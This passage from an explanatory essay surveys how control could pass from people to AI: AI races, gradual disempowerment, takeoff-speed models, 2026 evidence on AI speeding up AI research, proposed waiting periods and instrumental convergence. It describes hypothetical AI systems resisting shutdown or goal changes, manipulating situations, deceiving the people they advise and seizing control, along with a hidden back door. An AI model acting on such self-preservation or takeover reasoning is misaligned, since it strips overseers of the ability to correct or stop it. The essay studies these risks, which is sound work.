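The answer depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at only 2 because the winner risks war, loss of control of its own AI and a takeover at home by whoever runs it. A leader who dismissed those risks might set it at 9, and would then need p to be above one half to justify holding back. If the value is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the leader should always race. People who disagree about racing therefore disagree largely about how safe winning would be.

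Even leaders who take the danger seriously may race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think being at China's mercy is as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this kind of reasoning with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

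Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep states from using AI to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried would expect rivals to disable its project by secretly tampering with it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. They think this deterrence already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and harder to protect.

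Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion could frighten a government just as much. Sabotage would get harder, though, if better algorithms let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run.

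They also doubt that the United States and China are both racing to build superintelligence. China does not appear to be rushing, at least in public, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Even so, talk of a race could lead the two countries to start racing.

O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that warnings about a godlike machine and less careful competitors already serve the companies building AI. The warnings let these companies present themselves as humanity's guardians and win money, light regulation and authority. The warnings may still be true, even if the companies benefit from them. But if a government decides that one responsible company has to build superintelligence first, that company gains power over everyone else long before any superintelligence exists.

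A race could leave the AI itself in control, because it takes time and money away from safety work and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking what little gets done. If its makers keep control, they will be a small group with an overwhelming advantage over their own country as well as its rivals. Amadori and colleagues warn that such a group could carry out a sudden coup, or that a single engineer could do so with a hidden back door.

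The winner of a close race would also have less reason to give anything up. pimpale points out that someone who gains a decisive advantage while rivals are close behind should use it at once, because waiting lets them catch up. A state or machine with a secure lead could safely leave others their independence, but one that had only narrowly won might think this too dangerous.

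## How control could pass to machines without being seized

People could lose control even if nobody is racing to take it, simply because machines keep making decisions better, faster or more cheaply than they do. The power-grid example showed this in one industry. Some writers think it could happen to a whole civilisation without any AI attacking anyone.

### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* breaks the idea into five steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.)

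1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give AI systems most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems can often make other decisions too, which nobody gave them, because they are good enough to manipulate the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

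Step 1 is already true of some decisions. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) cites a large body of research since 1954 in which statistical prediction outdid human judgement in certain fields. He has argued for letting machines make more decisions for this reason, but he worries about where competition between companies and states will take this. AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if AI is only cheaper or faster, not wiser. A system that made slightly worse decisions than a manager at a thousandth of the price might still replace the manager.

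Step 3 is closer to a seizure of power, because the AI takes decisions for itself. The argument does not need this step, since people might hand over enough decisions on their own.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. People own a lot of software that far outperforms them, and it doesn't generally seem to disempower them. A route planner makes thousands of choices on a journey, but the driver picks the destination and notices if the car ends up somewhere else. So the number of decisions a machine makes is weak evidence of who is in control.

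But the driver's position depends on being able to judge the result. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old inheriting a trillion-dollar company. The child must hire an adult to run it but can't tell from interviews or references which applicants are honest. Even an eight-year-old can tell whether a route planner worked, but not whether a manager's twenty-year plan is good. Step 4 is plausible for decisions like the twenty-year plan, which the person in charge can't judge.

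Step 5 needs separate support, because a benevolent machine might give people a good future without leaving them in charge.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues describe how step 4 could happen without anyone seizing power. In what they call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence through many small delegations to AI. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to run them. Replacing people with AI removes that need, which may in turn weaken the influence of their votes, complaints and purchases.

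Firms need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so firms make things that people want. If machines do the work for less, wages shrink, and so does the share of production aimed at ordinary people.

States have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given governments a practical reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, and to worry about strikes and mutinies. If most of a government's revenue came from AI companies and its army consisted of machines, it could ignore the public with much less risk. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries where oil money has made rulers less dependent on their people. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. The analogy therefore suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on how strong a country's institutions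 are when the new money arrives.

Culture has needed people to make it and pass it on, so a belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves would tend to die out with them. Tom Davidson grants this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he is sceptical of much of the wider argument. Once human labour is no longer necessary, ideas that are bad for people could spread without that check.

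A change in any of these areas can lead to changes in the others. In one possible sequence, a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies drops a rule requiring human managers because the companies say it costs money. The companies automate further, wages fall, and people have less to spend on newspapers and political campaigns. AI-made news and entertainment, funded by the companies, present automated government as normal, and voters choose a party that promises more of it. Officials can point to a real benefit at every stage.

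Davidson asks why the three areas wouldn't just as easily keep one another in good condition, since they start that way. Rich, politically active citizens could tax AI and pay for a culture that suits them. Feedback alone can't explain why things would get worse instead, because it amplifies changes in either direction. A decline would need an initial cause, most likely competition.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contains an earlier form of the idea. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, starts from the fact that trial and error works much better on goals people can measure. Police can test many ways of reducing reported crime, but reports can also fall because victims have given up reporting. Powerful AI would widen the gap between the measure and what people cared about. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, until the system became too complex for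 them to correct. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He also describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves.

Christiano's scenario assumes that people have failed to align AI with what they want. Kulveit and colleagues go further, claiming that people could lose influence even if each system did roughly what its developer wanted. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow stage would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the stage could be short, perhaps around a year.

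### Two lenders

Competition can put cautious companies at a disadvantage even when their caution is worth the money. Suppose two lenders use the same AI to decide on loan applications. The AI costs $1 and takes a minute per application. One lender also has an employee review each decision, which adds $9 and two days. Without review, one decision in 1,000 is an error that costs somebody $20,000, an average of $20 per application. Review catches all these errors. The lender that skips it pays for only a tenth of the harm, or $2 per application, through complaints and lost customers, and applicants bear the rest.

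| Cost per application | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| AI and staff | $10 | $1 |
| Errors the lender pays for | $0 | $2 |
| Total for the lender | $10 | $3 |
| Errors applicants pay for | $0 | $18 |
| Total for everyone | $10 | $21 |

Review costs $9 and prevents $20 of harm, so it is worth the money. But the faster lender can charge $8, make a $5 profit and answer within a minute, while its cautious rival would lose $2 on every application at that price. Even if the rival's managers are sure that review is right, they will have to drop it, find customers willing to pay extra for it, or watch the business shrink.

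A law requiring every lender to review decisions would end the disadvantage, provided reviewers did more than click "approve". Making lenders pay for all the harm they cause would also work, because skipping review would then cost a lender $21 instead of $3. Liability has the advantage of letting lenders look for cheaper ways to prevent errors.

However, liability would stop protecting human review as the AI improved. If errors fell to one in 10,000, the average harm would be $2, and a lender would lose money by paying $9 to prevent it. The break-even point is about one error in 2,200. Past that point, only a law requiring review would keep people involved, and its supporters would need a reason other than accuracy, such as keeping enough trained staff to take over if the AI failed. No single lender's accounts would include the nationwide loss of those skills. This case should worry people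 most because every lender would be making a sensible decision.

Competition can also favour decisions that people wouldn't have made themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of people and AI that win because they are more efficient, although their work fits human values less well than the work of people alone. Important work could then drift away from what people value while people still take part in it.

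States have no government above them to impose a rule. If one army's officers take ten minutes to approve a strike and the other army's AI takes ten seconds, the slower side may think it is too dangerous to keep waiting for its officers' approval. Keeping officers in that role would take a treaty that both sides could check, which would be hard because software is much harder to count than missiles.

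### How much people delegate in 2026

Surveys from 2026 show that delegation to AI is well under way, though they measure transfers of work more often than transfers of power. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American workers whether AI now did all or mostly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks. The most common was data analysis, at 7.1%.

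Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. This fits the argument that control could pass gradually quite well, because a company can come to need fewer people without dismissing anyone. A company reorganised around AI may also find it harder to go back to working without it.

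Other figures are more modest. A YouGov survey reported by Fortune (2026) found that surprisingly few workers had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. The survey covered only employed people, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, 31% told the U.S. Census Bureau that it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter said less than one. The most common use was searching for information, which leaves the decision with the worker.

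In a June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A product's design can therefore change how much people delegate, even if they never decide to give up more control.

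Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Programmers and managers were heavily over-represented, so the figure doesn't describe workers in general. Users who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right about their own prospects, but delegation can still weaken the bargaining power of workers as a group.

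Some companies have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of surveyed organisations using autonomous AI agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who answered. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology professionals, which found that use of agents had risen sharply but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

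Together these figures give good support to step 2 of the inferiority argument, at least for its early stages, but they provide very little evidence about step 4. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, more automation doesn't by itself show that people have lost influence, and the loss would be permanent only if they had no realistic way to get it back. Data on how often organisations take decisions back from AI, and how long this takes, would be more useful. If the fall in Plumb's figures is real, many organisations could still change their minds in the summer of 2026.

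### Owners and voters

Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies and hold the votes. Davidson argues that income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them at more than half. Presidents and company heads would keep their formal powers and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose them, and there would be few enough of these leaders to make a deal. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

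People can keep a legal power they can no longer use, though, as the British monarch did with the veto. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but whose advisers falsely persuade them that they have succeeded. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. If their investments are stolen, people who live entirely on them have no wages to fall back on.

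The crown gave up much of its power under duress, which also gives Davidson some support. If today's rulers had to be forced in the same way, the transfer would be neither gradual nor peaceful. His objection seems strong against the claim that all people would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for anyone who isn't a large shareholder or a head of government.

### An AI for every citizen

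Davidson suggests that many of the political problems could be solved if everyone had an AI that represented their interests. It could read every proposed law, explain how the law would affect them and bargain on their behalf. Kulveit thinks this would help but not be enough. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he points out that companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and the individual sometimes outwits them. A cheap AI might have no chance of outwitting the best one a company could buy. A company could also build its AI systems to work together, while the AIs representing millions of citizens would have different aims.

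One reader replied that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have them debate in a giant parliament. This would deal with the inequality only if the government also stopped richer people and companies from using stronger systems outside the parliament. Kulveit likewise concludes that people would need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

Nobody knows how such bargaining would turn out. Kulveit describes his view as a bet, and his research group had to cut back its experiments on negotiation between AI systems for lack of money. A lot depends on whether better advice for everyone makes cooperation easier. If it does, citizens' representatives could agree on the rule that the two lenders needed. If smarter advisers mostly find new ways to gain an advantage, the cautious lender's problem will spread to other areas of life.

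### Resistance and the value of human decisions

People may refuse to go along. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows them down. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster and hardly anybody objects. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them may organise, strike or change the law long before AI could do so. He calls such a break, brought on by the expectation of advanced AI, a "social singularity".

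This is a gap in the argument, but resistance could still fail. Christiano expects popular reform movements to arise but be poorly aimed, and countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička himself doesn't predict that resistance will win. He also counts people's attachment to AI among the forces at work, so some people may organise on AI's side.

People may also want other people to make certain decisions, even if a machine would make them better. Chess fans still follow human champions whom a phone could beat, and many defendants would want a human jury no matter how accurate a machine was. Such preferences protect human roles best where everyone can see who is deciding. A loan applicant usually can't see that, and may not pay several dollars more for a human reviewer.

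Preferences can also change if AI produces most of what people read and watch. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire's mockery of the established order partly because no defender of that order was as witty. AI could make it easy for every side to write wittily, so a small group that wanted to keep people in charge might produce material as engaging as its opponents'. Whether that material reached an audience would depend on who ran the systems that determine what people see.

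## How fast control could pass

People who want to stay in charge need time to organise. How much time they would have depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable, how quickly society adopts it, and how quickly people lose the final say. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, refers only to capability. Adoption and the loss of human control can run well ahead of takeoff or far behind it.

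People often take a long time to make full use of a new technology. Engineers had practical electric motors in the 1880s, but factory owners took until the 1920s to rebuild most of American industry around them. In 2026 AI systems solved open problems in physics, while American workers who used AI mostly used it to look things up.

The final say can pass to an AI on a different timetable from improvements in its abilities. Tomorrow, an army could authorize a mediocre AI to open fire. A laboratory could own a superintelligence for a year while parliaments governed as before. In the power-grid example, the minister lost the practical ability to switch off the AI because power stations closed and people retired, which would have happened even if the AI had stopped improving.

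### Arguments for a fast and a slow takeoff

The best-known argument about takeoff took place in 2008 on a blog shared by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of a research institute devoted to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought a program that became good enough at improving its own design might go from unimpressive to overwhelming in weeks or even hours, inside a single laboratory. Only a few million years of evolution separate humans from chimpanzees, so he inferred that modest changes in a mind's design can greatly increase its abilities. An AI could also improve the same abilities it uses to improve itself.

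Hanson replied that ability consists mostly of a vast number of small pieces of know-how, which different firms discover and then sell, copy or steal, so he thought one project was unlikely to find enough of them alone to outgrow the rest of the world. He still thought machines might eventually make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of every 15 years or so, judging by the earlier shifts to farming and industry. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project would leave the others behind at least as much as they disagreed about speed.

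Events since then have partly supported each of them. Single systems have learned a very broad range of skills from one kind of training, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view. But they needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, and several companies have stayed within months of one another.

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. He expected a slow takeoff because many people would be trying to profit from AI, and somebody would build a slightly worse version of any very useful system a little earlier.

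Automating the last part of a job can speed it up much more than automating the rest. If AI did nine tenths of a researcher's work instantly, the remaining tenth would still limit the speed-up to ten times. Automating that tenth would remove the limit, so progress that had looked smooth could suddenly accelerate. Christiano's test measures output, which depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how able it is, so a laboratory could go through an intelligence explosion that barely showed in the economic statistics.

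In 2023, Tom Davidson modeled how quickly AI could become able to automate the world's cognitive work, based on spending on chips, improvements in hardware and software, and the gradual automation of research. He gave roughly even odds that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do a fifth of this work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. There is no sudden jump in his model because AI speeds up research well before it can fully automate it, but the transition is still short compared with the time most governments take to pass and enforce a major law.

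### A model of AI improving AI

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) looks more closely at a narrower case, in which AI improves only the software and uses existing chips. Eth and Davidson argue that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, they could start a runaway loop of software improvement. Whether they would depends on whether better software speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

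A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Software ability doubles when the same chips produce twice as much research. Let r be the number of times software ability doubles when cumulative research, meaning all the research that people or machines have done so far, doubles once.

To double the software, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 2 that is about 1.4, and at r = 0.5 it is 4. Each doubling starts from a total that is larger by the same factor, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before. Software that is twice as good does this research, which halves the time. Therefore:

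time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, five doublings, which make the software 32 times as good, take:

| r | Length of each doubling (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 372 |

When AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Good's intelligence explosion therefore requires r above 1 as well as a machine that can design better machines. At r = 0.5, such a machine would take 31 years to make improvements that would take it less than three years at r = 2.

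Eth and Davidson think the evidence on how research effort has improved AI algorithms suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in the model means r could be above 1. The evidence is indirect, because laboratories' computing power and staff grew together in the years it covers, and it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Modest errors in r would also matter, since five doublings take about 48 months at r = 1.2 and 87 months at r = 0.8.

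### What the model leaves out

At r = 2, the model has infinitely many doublings occurring within 41 months. This is impossible in reality, so something the model omits would have to stop the process. Any task presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, and software close to that minimum would have little room left to improve. Nobody knows how far current software is from that minimum.

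Experiments are a more immediate problem. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and a faster thinker with the same computers may spend much of its time waiting. Suppose researchers' labour and computing power matter equally, so that:

speed of research = √(labour × computing power)

If research speed rose with the square root of labour, ten times as much labour would make research only about 3.2 times as fast. With a fixed supply of computing power, doubling software efficiency would speed up research by a factor of √2, compared with 2 if speed rose in proportion to labour. Each doubling would take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. At r = 2, five doublings would take 60 months, compared with 34 in the proportional case.

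That version may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing that experiments need. If an experiment needs half as much, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same machines, which restores some of the lost speed. Eth and Davidson respond similarly to the objection that training a new system from scratch takes months: training could get faster as algorithms improve. But the extra experiments help only if small ones remain a good guide to large systems, and some ideas may need testing at full scale.

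Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* summarises a fuller model by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Alongside r, they estimate how much AI would speed up research when it first took over all of it, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many copies work in parallel. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of recent progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These figures come from feeding judgements rather than measurements through a model, and they leave a substantial chance of something much milder than Yudkowsky described.

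Better chips could drive an intelligence explosion too. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production, and consider how each would affect the distribution of power. A company could go through a software explosion in its existing data centres. Designing and manufacturing better chips would involve equipment makers, factories and mines in several countries, so those loops would be slower and more people could object.

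### The evidence from late 2026

By November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

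The central estimate is that a combined index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October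 2026*, 2026). The public evidence moderately supports the claim that the acceleration is real, but gives much weaker support to the claim that AI is the main cause.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much research labour would have to increase for overall AI progress to double. A model's ability depends on both software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up, Cotra estimates that labour has to increase about tenfold.

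Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People probably still misjudge their own speed, though the tools have improved enormously since then.

If the pace of progress doubled once and then held steady, r could still be below 1, and there would be no explosion. r depends on whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve. Cotra argues that even holding the faster pace takes a growing contribution from AI, because ideas get harder to find. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without people. ("RSI"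 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but a year of data is very little to extrapolate from.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the job and people remained involved. On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

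Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if the remaining improvements have become harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls well short of end-to-end automation. But he was speaking as the head of a company with products to sell, and he gave no measurement like the one in the October report, so his remark is weak evidence that the finding had gone out of date in under two months.

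Progress can also speed up without AI doing research. A new kind of model, for example, could raise the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to past scores on four measures of AI ability and tests how well each curve predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

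METR and Google studied different companies, so their findings don't have to agree. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that it may not apply to more complex work. Most likely, AI was greatly speeding up research in at least one leading company while people still did part of the work. The best thing to watch is probably how long people keep doing some of it, because the model of r assumes that they have stopped.

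### What speed does to control

To stay in control of an AI system, people need time to notice problems and correct them. Suppose it takes them six months to notice a problem, agree on its cause and fix it. In the example with five doublings, the last two take about 7 months at r = 2, enough for one correction. At r = 1 they take 24 months, enough for four. At r = 0.5 they take 24 years. At r = 2, people would have almost no chance to learn from a mistake while the AI was becoming most dangerous.

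A fast takeoff may produce about as many new models and alarming incidents as a slow one, but each new model arrives before people have understood what went wrong with the last. Investigators might still be reading the records of an incident when a much more capable system replaces the one that caused it.

A lead also matters more as progress speeds up. At r = 2, a project three months ahead of its rival begins with software roughly a fifth better. By the fifth doubling, each doubling takes three months, so the leader's software is twice as good, even though the rival has not slowed down or made a mistake. If the doublings kept getting shorter, an ordinary commercial lead could grow towards a decisive strategic advantage before anyone had time to copy the leader, negotiate or interfere.

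Political institutions have particular trouble keeping up with rapid change. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He compares politics to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to fit perhaps a century of technological progress into a few years and to force many decisions at once, on new weapons, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. At ten times the historical pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have been 31 hours. President Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards air strikes and took several days to change their minds.

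Governments could use AI to decide faster, which would make some of their problems easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people can leave everything to later, better systems, because some hard-to-reverse decisions would come before those systems existed. Relying on AI to keep up with AI would also give AI more of the judgement that people were trying to keep.

A slow takeoff isn't automatically safer. The two lenders who dropped human review had plenty of time, and more time would only have made their customers more dependent. Extra years help if people use them to keep a fallback, test systems and agree on rules.

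### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued in September for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. Two months later, he proposed a way to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His principles for American law include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

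The wait would delay when a model's improvements feed back into research, and give evaluators time to look for problems that a laboratory in a hurry would miss. It would have the most effect in a very fast takeoff, because a two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one if software doubles every year, but far behind if it doubles every month.

A rule that delays the use of new AI models for safety testing has to define when the delay begins. A model keeps changing during training, and a company could be using intermediate versions long before it announced a finished product. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests requiring the company to send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version. For a set number of days afterward, the company could use that version only for safety testing, though it could continue training it.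 In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one version early, for instance to stop another AI that was already causing harm.

The main objection is that such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by about four months, because researchers carried on with the best AI model they were already allowed to use. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two".

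Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project itself. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from closely related versions of one model, so they do not independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

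Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks while other research continues. Lifland's group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines that six more generations of Claude separate self-improving AI from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström, who had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, thinks developers should stop.

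Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

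The two men agree that a waiting period is worth having. Even its critics' figures are significant for a takeoff measured in months, since four months is most of the time the last two doublings take at r = 2. How much the waiting period adds to human control depends on what evaluators can find in 60 days and whether anyone can extend it when they find something.

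## Why a powerful agent might keep power whatever its goals

An AI could gain control suddenly or gradually. According to a well-known argument, an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to keep power, so the AI's exact goals would affect what it did next less than one might expect.

### Useful for almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought designers could limit them.

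Omohundro's best-known example is a robot that wants only to play chess. Nobody gave it a goal of survival, but it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because once unplugged "it cannot play or win any games of chess" (quoted in Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*). It would also resist attempts to make it like checkers too, because it would then play less chess, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

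An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a few instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He named this the instrumental convergence thesis. The goals he lists are survival, preserving one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

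Bostrom thinks a software agent may value keeping its goals more than its own survival, because it can copy itself or move to another machine. Such an agent might hand the planet to a successor with the same goals and then switch itself off.

Even a modest goal may not limit what an agent does. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking unless doing so had a downside or it had something better to do.

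Bostrom also describes exceptions. An agent may gain little by trying to gather resources that rivals have already claimed. It may even have a reason to change its own goals if it needs partners to trust it. It could then make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. This reason would apply mainly before an AI gained sole control, because afterward it would have no partners it needed to reassure.

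In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent that let its goals drift would not be making a mistake. But a robot that chose whichever action it expected to lead to the most chess would still resist having its goals changed.

### When an agent would give power up

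For an agent that already holds power, the choice comes down to comparing two futures. Suppose it scores them on a scale where 100 means that its ordinary goals do as well as they possibly could. Let:

- K be the score it expects if it keeps the final say
- C be the cost of keeping it, such as the effort of dealing with resistance
- P be the score it expects if people have the final say
- H be the value it places on human rule for its own sake

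An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to cede control to people unless:

P + H ≥ K − C

P must include the chance that people would use their power to change the agent's goals or switch it off. The invented figures below show how much the results could differ for three agents.

| Agent | P | H | K | C | P + H | K − C | Choice |
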